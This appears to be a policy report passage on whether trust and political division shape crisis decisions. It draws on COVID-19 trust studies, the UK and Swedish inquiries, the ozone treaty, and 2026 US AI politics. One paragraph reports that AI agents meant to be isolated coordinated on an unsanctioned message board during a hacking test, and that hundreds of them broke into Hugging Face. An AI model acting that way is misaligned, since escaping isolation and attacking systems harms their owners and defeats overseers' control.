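More trust is not always better in a crisis, because people who believe the government has a danger under control may see less need to protect themselves. In *The paradox of trust perceived risk and public compliance* (2020), Catherine Wong and Olivia Jensen described this in Singapore, where trust in the government is very high.

Wong and Jensen followed social media and held online focus groups between January and April 2020. The government emphasised how bad things might get so that people would not become complacent, but people still thought the risk was low, and many did not follow the official advice. IPUR (2020), the research institute in Singapore where Wong and Jensen worked, concluded that high trust went with lower compliance and a belief that individuals did not need to act.

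Wong and Jensen called their assessment preliminary. Focus groups can show how people reason, but they are a poor way to find out whether the most trusting people are the least careful, which requires asking the same people about both their trust and their precautions.

In *Government trust, perceptions of COVID-19 and behaviour change*, Lim, Lim and colleagues (2020) surveyed a group in Singapore seven times as it grew to 633 people. Those who trusted the government's communications were less likely to expect to catch the virus. Their odds of expecting infection were 0.6 times those of less trusting people, so if half of the less trusting expected to be infected, about 38 per cent of the trusting would.

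But the trusting people took more precautions. They washed their hands more often and, once the government advised it, were more likely to avoid crowds and wear masks. They were also more likely to regard the virus as a threat to Singapore. It seems that people can feel personally safe and still follow official advice, perhaps because they feel safe when everyone follows it. The surveys are the better evidence on whether trust reduces caution, although they cover only the part of Wong and Jensen's argument that concerns individuals, and people may exaggerate their own good behaviour.

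The surveys also found a different danger in trust, which made people follow official advice whether or not it was good. Singapore's government first said that masks were mainly for people who were ill, then in April 2020 told everyone to wear one in public. People who trusted the government were more likely to agree with each recommendation.

Singapore did not suffer badly from any complacency. A few months later, IPUR's *Insights and Commentaries* (2020) called the country's response effective. In the comparison of 177 countries, Singapore was among the most successful at preventing both infection and death.

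For *Risk-driven or authority-based*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,305 people in China about their worries, their trust and how well they had followed the rules. They report that trust in the government and in medical experts increased compliance directly but weakened the effect of risk perception, which they call a "trust paradox". Their results appear to support the paradox but fit another explanation better.

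Their model measures each effect on a common scale, where 0 means no association. Greater worry had a direct association with compliance of 0.05. It also had two small indirect associations, −0.015 through trust in government and −0.009 through trust in experts, which together cancelled about half of the direct one. They are negative because worried people trusted the government and experts less, and people with less trust complied less. This link between low trust and low compliance is almost the opposite of what Wong and Jensen describe.

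Two of the four questions about worry concerned losing work and being quarantined, so many "worried" people may have feared the government's measures more than the virus. The strongest predictor of compliance was what Zhang and colleagues call authoritarian values, which they measured by asking whether people trusted officials and thought government policies were generally correct. This measure is hard to distinguish from trust in government.

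Almost all the respondents were under 30, and they shared the survey with one another on social media, so the results may not apply to older people. At face value, the results suggest that trust made young Chinese people more likely to follow the rules.

Comparisons between countries provide better evidence that trust can backfire. Woelfert and Kunst (2020), in *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19*, found that people in countries with more political trust kept less distance from others during the first wave. Infections also grew faster in countries with more interpersonal trust. One possible reason is that trusting people meet others more often, which spreads the virus.

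The results for individuals were inconsistent. In a British survey, neither trust in government nor trust in other people clearly predicted distancing on its own, but among people who distrusted the government, those who trusted others distanced less. This pattern did not appear in a second British sample, where people who trusted others were more willing to keep their distance. The first survey took place eight days before Britain's lockdown, when people who trusted the government had less official reason to stay at home.

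Trust may also affect how governments act. Devine and colleagues describe a study which found that more trusting countries in the European Union introduced restrictions later. A government that expects its citizens to behave responsibly may see less need for rules. This works well if citizens do behave responsibly, but otherwise it wastes time.

Interpersonal trust can also help mistakes spread within a community. Marziali and colleagues cite research suggesting that close social ties reduced infections in liberal American counties but increased them in conservative ones. People who trust their neighbours tend to do what their neighbours do, which could help explain why interpersonal trust predicts fewer infections in some studies and more in others.

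### From vaccines to training runs

Evidence from the pandemic partly supports the second claim in the chain. People who trusted the authorities usually followed the rules more closely, and more trusting countries vaccinated more people. Infections were most strongly associated with interpersonal trust, but the evidence of causation is weakest for that link because researchers can't assign trust to countries at random.

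None of these studies measures damage done by AI. The data on infections and deaths end in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and no study separated the effect of social media algorithms from other influences on trust. Research on Fox News comes closest to showing that what people see affects their behaviour, since it found that the channel influenced how much distance viewers kept from others. But people have argued over partisan television for decades, and its effects don't depend on AI.

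The results can still suggest how much AI's damage to trust might matter in another pandemic. If AI reduced the share of Americans who trust others by 2 percentage points (an invented figure), and the association among the states were entirely causal, deaths in a pandemic like the last one would rise by about 2.8 per cent, or 35,000. With the figures from the county study, there would be fewer than 2,000 extra deaths. A drop in trust too small for most surveys to detect could therefore cause many deaths, but the estimate depends almost entirely on which study we believe.

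These numbers would not apply to an order to halt a training run, which does not depend on millions of people changing their behaviour. American pandemic restrictions are a closer comparison, because governments were trying to maintain a burdensome policy while voters disagreed about it. By late March 2020, at least 90 per cent of states had closed schools or businesses, limited gatherings or told people to stay at home. Protests and election-year politics began to weaken this agreement among the states in April, and when infections later surged again, Democratic-leaning states were more likely to bring the rules back.

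Cross-party agreement on an emergency policy therefore began to weaken within weeks, even though people were visibly dying. A halt to AI development might have to last much longer, with no visible deaths to justify it. Individuals could also find it harder to protect themselves from the effects of political division. People who believed the warnings about COVID-19 could get vaccinated whatever their neighbours thought, but they would have no comparable protection from a dangerous AI system that a divided government failed to stop.

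## When governments and experts decided badly

Most research on trust in the pandemic is about whether people followed the rules. A few people may have to make a decision about advanced AI quickly, so a closer parallel is whether governments chose the right rules in time. If pressure from a misinformed public caused the worst choices, damage to public knowledge could well impair decisions about AI. But if ministers and their advisers misjudged the danger themselves, a better-informed public might not have helped much.

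### Britain's lost month

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), 166 witnesses testified about how the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast made their main decisions. The retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, Heather Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, summarised their response as "too little, too late". The main dates in 2020 were:

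- **22 January.** The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers, held its first meeting on the virus.
- **End of January.** By now it should have been clear that the virus was a "serious and immediate threat", the Inquiry found, as BBC News reported.
- **February.** Hallett calls this "a lost month". The prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March.
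- **13 March.** It became clear that there were several times as many cases as advisers had estimated.
- **16 March.** The government asked people to keep their distance from others, and to isolate if anyone in their household had symptoms.
- **23 March.** It ordered people to stay at home.

Ministers knew early on that, in the worst case their planners considered reasonable, up to 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus and a very large number would die. But Britain did too little testing to see how far the virus had spread, and the health secretary, Matt Hancock, repeatedly assured the Cabinet that the country was well prepared. His department's top official did not correct this impression, which the Inquiry said "obscured reality" (quoted in Markson, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). The Cabinet got this misleading information from a government department, not from social media or a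 confused public.

Advisers were also wrong about the public. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, and Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, at first preferred to delay a lockdown because they feared "behavioural fatigue", meaning that people would tire of restrictions and stop following them when they mattered most. This idea "had no grounding in behavioural science and proved damaging", according to the Inquiry's report, quoted in The New World's *The lessons we need to learn from the Covid inquiry*. SAGE had its own group of behavioural scientists, but the government made too little use of it. Other government teams also gave advice on behaviour, and Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that this left nobody clearly accountable for the advice about fatigue.

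Other assumptions about the public favoured delay. Some members of SAGE did not think a lockdown would be politically acceptable. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, told the Inquiry that advisers had warned ministers not to act "too early", so as to preserve public confidence, according to The Independent's *Ministers were warned not to bring in Covid interventions ‘too early’*.

When the lockdown came, most people complied. They might have been less willing a few weeks earlier, before they had seen hospitals fill up, but the advisers could have investigated this instead of guessing. A government could make the same mistake about AI by rejecting a halt to a training run because it wrongly assumed that voters would not accept one. It might correct that mistake with better polling, but not by informing voters better.

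### What a week's delay cost

The Inquiry's best-known figure, from a model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, is that locking down a week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48 per cent. Small delays can greatly increase deaths in an epidemic because infections multiply. If infections double in a week, the same restrictions imposed a week earlier start with half as many infections, and about half as many people die in that wave.

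The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees Britain's official statistics, found two faults in how the Inquiry presented the figure. The report's summary said that modelling had "established" it, which overstated the certainty of an estimate that depends on assumptions. The summary also described the figure as the effect of an earlier lockdown, but Ferguson had estimated the effect of starting both the lockdown and the voluntary measures a week sooner.

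In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive. But he stood by the conclusion that the lockdown came too late, because that conclusion rested on all the evidence, not just one model.

Other critics object to more than the wording. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that the Inquiry never explored why people in government accepted faulty assumptions so uncritically. An article in UnHerd (2025) accuses the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce deaths. The Inquiry did not claim that an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's total of 227,000 deaths over the whole pandemic.

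But someone who doubts that lockdowns work can still agree that the government acted too late. Hallett thinks that if the voluntary measures had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

### The same mistake with better information

Lack of information cannot explain what happened that autumn. Scientists had predicted a second wave since early in the pandemic, and testing had improved greatly. SAGE advised a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, but Johnson rejected it, and England entered a second national lockdown on 5 November. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed more restrictions, but waited until 23 October to impose a lockdown. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

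Northern Ireland is the closest match to the worry about political division. Its ministers, who come from rival parties that share power, let restrictions lapse for a week before bringing them back, and cases rose by 25 per cent. The ministers may have been reflecting divisions among their voters, but the Inquiry blames disputes among the politicians themselves.

Leaders also gave people good reasons to distrust them. In late 2021, the press revealed that Downing Street staff had held parties during Covid restrictions. In one poll, almost half of respondents said they were unlikely to follow the Christmas rules because of the parties. This damage to trust came from accurate reporting, so a healthier information environment would not have prevented it.

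The Inquiry's report was meant to examine how governments made decisions, so we should expect it to find more fault with them than with the public. People also disagree about which decision-makers were most to blame. Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, says that scientists were "completely wrong" on most of the big questions in early 2020 and that the Inquiry covered this up. But the Inquiry did criticise Vallance and other scientists for advising against an early lockdown, as the Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report* points out.

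### Sweden and the limits of trust

Swedes trust one another and their authorities more than most Europeans do, so Sweden is a useful test of whether trust leads to better decisions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its government relied mainly on voluntary guidance. The Swedish COVID-19 Commission (2022) judged this approach "fundamentally correct", and Sweden had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in Europe over 2020 and 2021.

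But in spring 2020, Sweden's death rate was at times among the highest in Europe. The Commission concluded that the government had done too little, too late. The strategy depended on protecting older people while the virus spread among everyone else, which turned out to be "more of a hope than a plan of action". The Commission thought Sweden should have temporarily closed restaurants, shopping centres and similar places in mid-March.

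It blamed much of the delay on the government relying too heavily on its own experts. Until late autumn, ministers accepted the Public Health Agency's assessments almost without question, and one person, the agency's director-general, was ultimately responsible for them. The agency set up an advisory group of outside scientists only in mid-April, after it had settled on its approach.

The same government handled the economy differently, putting speed ahead of precision. It announced emergency spending on 11 March and set aside more than 300 billion kronor for 2020, but used only half of it. With the virus, the agency wanted evidence that a measure would work before recommending it. The Commission preferred the fire service's rule of sending enough engines for a major fire and recalling any that aren't needed.

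That rule makes most sense when a false alarm does little harm. An unnecessary lockdown does far more harm than sending out a fire engine unnecessarily, and the Commission opposed long or repeated lockdowns. It considered their effect highly uncertain because many countries that used them fared worse than Sweden. Hallett, however, says that Britain's lockdowns "undoubtedly saved lives". Both inquiries concluded that their governments should have acted sooner.

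High trust probably helped Sweden by making people more willing to follow voluntary advice. It did not make the government's early decisions good ones.

### Did experts suppress reasonable dissent?

The Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee also blame experts, but for going too far. In their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025), they argue that health authorities and much of the press treated reasonable doubts about restrictions as ignorant or immoral.

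Before the pandemic, according to Macedo and Lee, many planners doubted that such restrictions would work. In 2019, for example, the World Health Organization recommended against quarantining people exposed to the virus in a flu pandemic. Governments abandoned their earlier plans in March 2020, after China's lockdown appeared to succeed and Ferguson's team forecast huge numbers of deaths. Macedo and Lee say governments did not properly weigh the harms, which fell most heavily on children and on workers who could not do their jobs from home.

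Macedo and Lee's main example of suppressed dissent is the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, in which scientists from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford proposed protecting the most vulnerable while everyone else returned to normal life. Francis Collins, who led the US National Institutes of Health, responded by emailing colleagues to call for a "quick and devastating published take down". Macedo and Lee compared American states and found that those with stricter measures did not have fewer COVID-19 deaths before vaccines arrived. If they are right, an open debate might have spared people some very harmful policies.

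Public health researchers reply that the scientists who wrote the declaration did get a hearing, since they met the US health secretary within days, and that strong criticism is not the same as censorship. In the John Snow Memorandum, published in *The Lancet* that month, other scientists argued that nobody could shield the vulnerable while the virus spread freely around them. Sweden's experience supports that argument. The first vaccines were also only two months away, so many people who avoided infection that winter could be vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus.

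Critics also question the comparison between states. New York and New Jersey had severe outbreaks before anyone knew how to respond, then imposed strict rules because of them. That sequence can make strict rules look useless even if they saved lives. Bollyky and colleagues found fewer infections in states with more restrictions, though Macedo and Lee compared deaths.

Even if Collins was right about the declaration, he could still have been wrong to discourage debate about it. The inquiries suggest that taking advice from too narrow a group is dangerous whether that group favours looser or stricter restrictions. In Britain and Sweden, the official experts were at first too slow to recommend restrictions and should have listened to critics who wanted stricter measures. The Institute for Government notes that the team supporting British ministers was closed to outside views, so its advice became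 law with little challenge.

### The ozone treaty of 1987

Governments have sometimes made good decisions before the science was settled. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. In September 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs were causing the thinning, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cutting the main CFCs by half by the end of the century.

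Public concern had helped long before the negotiations. In the 1970s American consumers bought fewer spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in them. Few of these consumers could have explained the chemistry, but they believed the warning and could easily buy something else.

About 150 scientists from several countries also gave the negotiators a shared set of facts by producing a joint assessment of the ozone layer before serious treaty talks began. The negotiators could therefore argue about how much to cut without each country relying on its own experts.

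CFC producers resisted regulation for years, including the American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply. But in 1986, American producers backed international limits. They had lost most of the spray-can market and feared a new US law that would not bind their European competitors. They also hoped to sell substitutes. Public concern in one large country had thus helped give its companies a reason to want a treaty.

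AI companies might similarly prefer rules that also bind their competitors over holding back alone. But DuPont gave up a small part of its business, whereas a company that agreed to stop developing more capable AI would give up its main product.

The treaty's first terms did not have to be right, because governments had agreed to review them as the science improved. In 1990, they replaced the cut with a complete phase-out.

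### How far the comparison with AI goes

A decision about AI resembles the ozone treaty in some ways and the pandemic response in others. The table compares both with one such decision, an order to halt a training run.

| | Pandemic | Ozone layer | Halting a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Almost everyone, every day | Mainly chemical companies | One company, or a few |
| When results appear | Within days or weeks | After years or decades | Perhaps never, if the halt prevents the harm |
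| Chance to correct a mistake | Several waves | Regular revisions of the treaty | Possibly none |
| Who holds the evidence | Hospitals, laboratories and other countries | Independent scientists | Mainly the company |
| Who bears the direct cost | The whole population | Producers and their customers | The company, its investors and its customers |

The lessons about mass compliance transfer least well, though a government may need public support to keep a halt in place.

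Decisions about advanced AI are harder to get right because of the lack of feedback. British ministers saw new figures every day and still repeated in the autumn the mistake they had made in the spring. If a halt to AI development prevented a disaster, there would be no such figures to show it. Smaller accidents could give some warning, but only if the most dangerous systems fail in minor ways first.

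The lesson about misleading assurances is even more important for AI. Hancock's department judged its own readiness, just as AI companies test their own models. Ministers who doubted the department could at least look at the hospitals in northern Italy, but officials may have no other way to check an AI company's claims unless they or independent testers have access to the model.

Governments could also prepare for a halt. None of Britain's four governments had planned how to impose or end a lockdown. For AI, governments could decide beforehand which test results would justify a halt, who could order it and what the company would have to show before resuming. Planning would make it harder for officials to delay because of a hunch about what the public will accept.

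Sweden's experience suggests that officials need advice from more than one source, because if they all rely on one agency, they may not find out that other experts disagree with it. Other sources would help less if the agency and its critics used the same AI models.

The evidence from Britain and Sweden gives little support to the idea that a misinformed public causes the worst early decisions in an emergency. It gives more reason to worry about how AI affects the information that ministers and their advisers use.

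Governments will also need to learn faster than they did from the pandemic. In the summer of 2020, the Institute for Government called for a rapid review so that ministers could apply its lessons before the second wave. The Inquiry did not report on these decisions until November 2025, and the UK Government (2026) responded the following March, six years after the first lockdown.

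## How publics and governments have handled AI so far

American politics in 2025 and 2026 provides the most direct evidence on the third claim in the chain, that damaged public knowledge impairs decisions about advanced AI in particular. Few Americans trust the federal government, and the two parties' supporters dislike each other intensely. If low trust and division stop a country from recognising or acting on the dangers of AI, the United States should already show signs of it.

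### What people believe and want

Most American voters oppose the building of superintelligent AI, the main ambition of the leading AI companies. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters from the end of September 2026. The survey defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of those asked, 58 per cent opposed companies building it, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Sampling error alone could move either figure by about 3 points. The share opposed is close to the 63 per cent who favour a pause, according to Austin.

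Voters were worried about AI well before the incidents of 2026. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 possible harms, from invasions of privacy to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the harms as more likely and worse than the researchers did, and were more in favour of slowing or pausing AI development. About 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of researchers wanted technology companies to manage the risks, while more than half of each group preferred treaties and international organisations.

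The gap between voters and researchers is an unreliable measure of public ignorance. Voters may have been alarmist, or researchers complacent about their own work, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. They also emailed 8,000 researchers to get their sample of 120, so those who replied may not be typical. And since experts disagree about superintelligence, there is no agreed answer to judge the public's beliefs by.

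*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In the survey, 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. However, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. People can therefore want strict rules for AI without giving politicians a reason to act quickly.

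### Does opinion divide by party?

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats agree more about AI than their politicians do. The best recent evidence comes from votes on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 local contests in November 2026. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit polls opposed a new data centre in their area, although they still voted for Republican candidates.

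People can oppose a nearby data centre without fearing superintelligence. Many object to the noise, the water use or the effect on their electricity bills, and would object to a steelworks for similar reasons.

None of these surveys asked supporters of both parties the same question year after year, so they cannot show whether opinion has become more partisan. Politicians' actions suggest that each party was divided over AI regulation in December 2025. That month, President Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws, which Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes as a challenge to voters in both Democratic and Republican states. The same week, New York's Democratic governor weakened the RAISE Act, her state's AI safety bill, according to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter.

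By the following autumn the Democrats had largely claimed the issue. Their candidates in more than 130 federal and governors' races aired adverts against technology companies or data centres, according to a report quoted by Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*. Some Republicans tried to claim it too. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, grew more sceptical of them before the election. (A super PAC is a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.)

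Voters do not polarise much over an issue when both parties compete to take the same side. They could polarise over AI if support for AI rules became a mark of being a Democrat, as mask-wearing did during the pandemic. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, published on Schneier on Security, predicts that the direction the issue takes will depend on unforeseeable events and on how partisans exploit them.

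### From a break-in to a task force

The first widely reported warning sign of 2026 came in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

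*AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that public attention surged in September after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". Low trust in institutions did not stop these warnings from spreading. People who distrust AI companies may even be more likely to believe a warning from someone who has just quit one.

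On 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Twenty days later, he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on the risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and the risk of losing control of AI models. It also ordered a system for reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

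The government appears to have corrected a mistake within three weeks, though an election was a month away and a task force commits a president to very little. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He had become more willing to discuss the danger but still opposed strict rules, so his disbelief was probably not the only obstacle to regulation, and may not have been the main one.

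California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A month earlier, eight state attorneys general had sued the company, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors and using a legal argument taken from a case against Meta.

Social media followed a similar course. Congress never passed meaningful rules for it, so judges and juries did most of the regulating, as the journalist Casey Newton argues in an article summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Lawsuits can make companies more careful, and they make evidence public. But a court usually acts after someone has suffered harm, and the worst outcomes from AI would leave nobody to sue. Persily thinks existing liability law could deal with some specific harms from AI but would be inadequate for existential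 risk.

### What candidates told voters

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and several of their best-known winners had campaigned against data centres. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in Texas, called for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat a senator he had called "the face of data centers". The new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all took a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

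Candidates talked much less about the dangers at stake in the largest decisions. In almost half of the key battleground races, the Democrats' House campaign committee recommended messages about AI and data centres, particularly attacks on Republicans who had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for developers. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one advert in Montana did feature the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, published a plan that combined regulation with public ownership, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*.

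A voter who followed the campaign would therefore have heard much about electricity prices and tax breaks but little about how to tell whether a new model is safe.

### Where the money went

Two networks of super PACs, both funded partly by the AI industry, tried to influence AI policy. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to part of the network, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

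The AI super PAC Leading the Future did badly in the general election. It spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of its other general election money went to safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the next morning.

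The groups that favoured stronger safeguards outspent the other side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million (Gage 2026, *The AI factions*), so this was not simply a victory of public opinion over money. All 11 candidates whom two of these groups targeted lost. But most Republicans whom either network supported also lost, so the national swing against the party probably mattered more than any of the spending.

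The most expensive contest suggests the same. In June, Public First spent about $15 million to help Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, win a Democratic primary in New York, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. If he is right, an attempt to discourage regulation drew attention to the case for it, which fits Culpepper's finding that business loses influence when the public is watching.

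The same investigation found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Secret funding makes it harder for voters to judge a message because they cannot consider what its funders stand to gain.

### Did AI move votes?

Analysts disagree about whether AI affected the result, partly because pollsters asked different questions. The figures in the table come from Hashim and colleagues, Mills, Gage and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

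| Poll | What it asked about | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding their vote | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
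| NBC News exit poll | How much the issue affected their vote | 56% called it a crucial or major factor |

The last figure is consistent with the others. Someone angry about a rising electricity bill might name the cost of living as the most important issue and also call data centres a major factor. Voters in the exit poll could rate several issues highly, whereas respondents in the other polls had to choose one. Questions about whether something was a factor tend to produce high numbers, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing.

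Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small number of committed voters can still matter. If 1 per cent of voters decided entirely on AI, and 80 per cent of them chose the candidate who promised stricter rules, that candidate's margin would grow by 0.6 points. The effect would be smaller if some of these voters would have chosen the same candidate anyway. This could decide a very close race, but few races were that close in such a one-sided year.

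Reason, a libertarian magazine, says data centres hurt the Republicans, but one finding it reports suggests otherwise: Democrats who emphasised data centres in their adverts tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. The magazine suggests that Republicans had adopted the same position, so the adverts no longer set a candidate apart. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try a new message. A campaign would have to air the adverts in randomly chosen areas to separate these explanations. Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, reports that Democrats bought $4 million of adverts in late October to test anxiety about AI in four swing districts, but four results in a landslide election cannot show whether the adverts worked.

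Both networks have an interest in whether politicians think AI wins votes, because safety groups gain influence if they do and industry groups gain if they don't. Hashim and colleagues conclude that AI had a small but meaningful influence, mainly through worries about corruption, jobs and bills.

Politicians' beliefs about an election may matter more than the actual result. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's money less after its losses. That could change the law even if they have misread the result.

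### False claims and effective messages

People have begun to make conspiratorial claims about AI, such as that AI companies are deliberately destroying jobs to make everyone dependent on a state income. Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories, discusses this example in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form*. The claim goes much further than the reasonable suspicion that AI companies hide damaging information. Believers can treat any evidence against such a plot as part of it.

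Dow compares this with the pandemic, when similar claims contributed to resistance to public health measures. He wants people to respond before such beliefs take hold, which implies that most have not yet taken hold. His other example is Trump, who claimed without evidence that efforts to restrict AI and data centres were a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. So conspiratorial thinking can make people dismiss the dangers of AI as well as exaggerate them.

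Suspicion also affects how people treat ordinary information. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard focus group members wonder whether data centres would expand surveillance. When he explained that the centres support services like GPS and Netflix, some replied that those already worked well. Their reply was fair, and a pollster or company could easily mistake such disagreement for ignorance. Neither Buchanan nor Dow attributes any of these beliefs to AI-generated content.

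Campaigners who accept that AI is dangerous can distort the debate too. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people act, for example by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes. Each person was shown four random messages 15 times, and each time chose the most and least compelling. Overall, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

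This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six persuade people. It also measures which message people find compelling rather than what they do. The two can differ: Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI arguments that changed the most minds led few people to sign a petition. The test also predates the break-in at Hugging Face and the resignations, which may have made existential risk seem less abstract.

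Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children to create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. The 2026 campaign fits their view that everyday concerns mobilise people. But they also recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as suicides after conversations with chatbots, "regardless of how common they may be". They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. A campaign that relies on this bias may win support for good laws while leaving people with a less accurate picture of the risks.

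Public concern about today's AI may also lead to laws that don't address the dangers of advanced AI. Age limits will satisfy a voter who wants to protect children from chatbots, but they do nothing about a dangerous training run. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether concern about the first problem carries over to the second.

### Concern ahead of policy

The record is evidence against the strongest version of the third claim, that a distrustful and divided country cannot recognise the danger of advanced AI. Most voters wanted limits on it, opposition to data centres crossed party lines, and the public learned of a serious incident through an independent investigation. AI had barely featured in the previous national election.

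The evidence that the country can decide well is weaker. The clearest decisions voters made themselves were local limits on data centres. Goldman Sachs warned that moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American capacity, according to Hashim. Such limits might slow AI development, but they would not ensure that anyone tested a new model. Newton points out that companies can build elsewhere. And voters who oppose data centres because of their electricity bills might stop objecting if the companies paid for the power.

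A national law could do more. Hashim expects Congress to pass one early in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. It would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act, an existing bipartisan bill. Lori Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote that bill, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that her party cannot wait until the 2028 election.

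Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that Trump can veto any bill. On the morning after the election, the Democrats seemed likely to have up to 56 senators and 261 members of the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to override a veto. They would also need to agree among themselves, but Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect that pressure to deliver results will split them.

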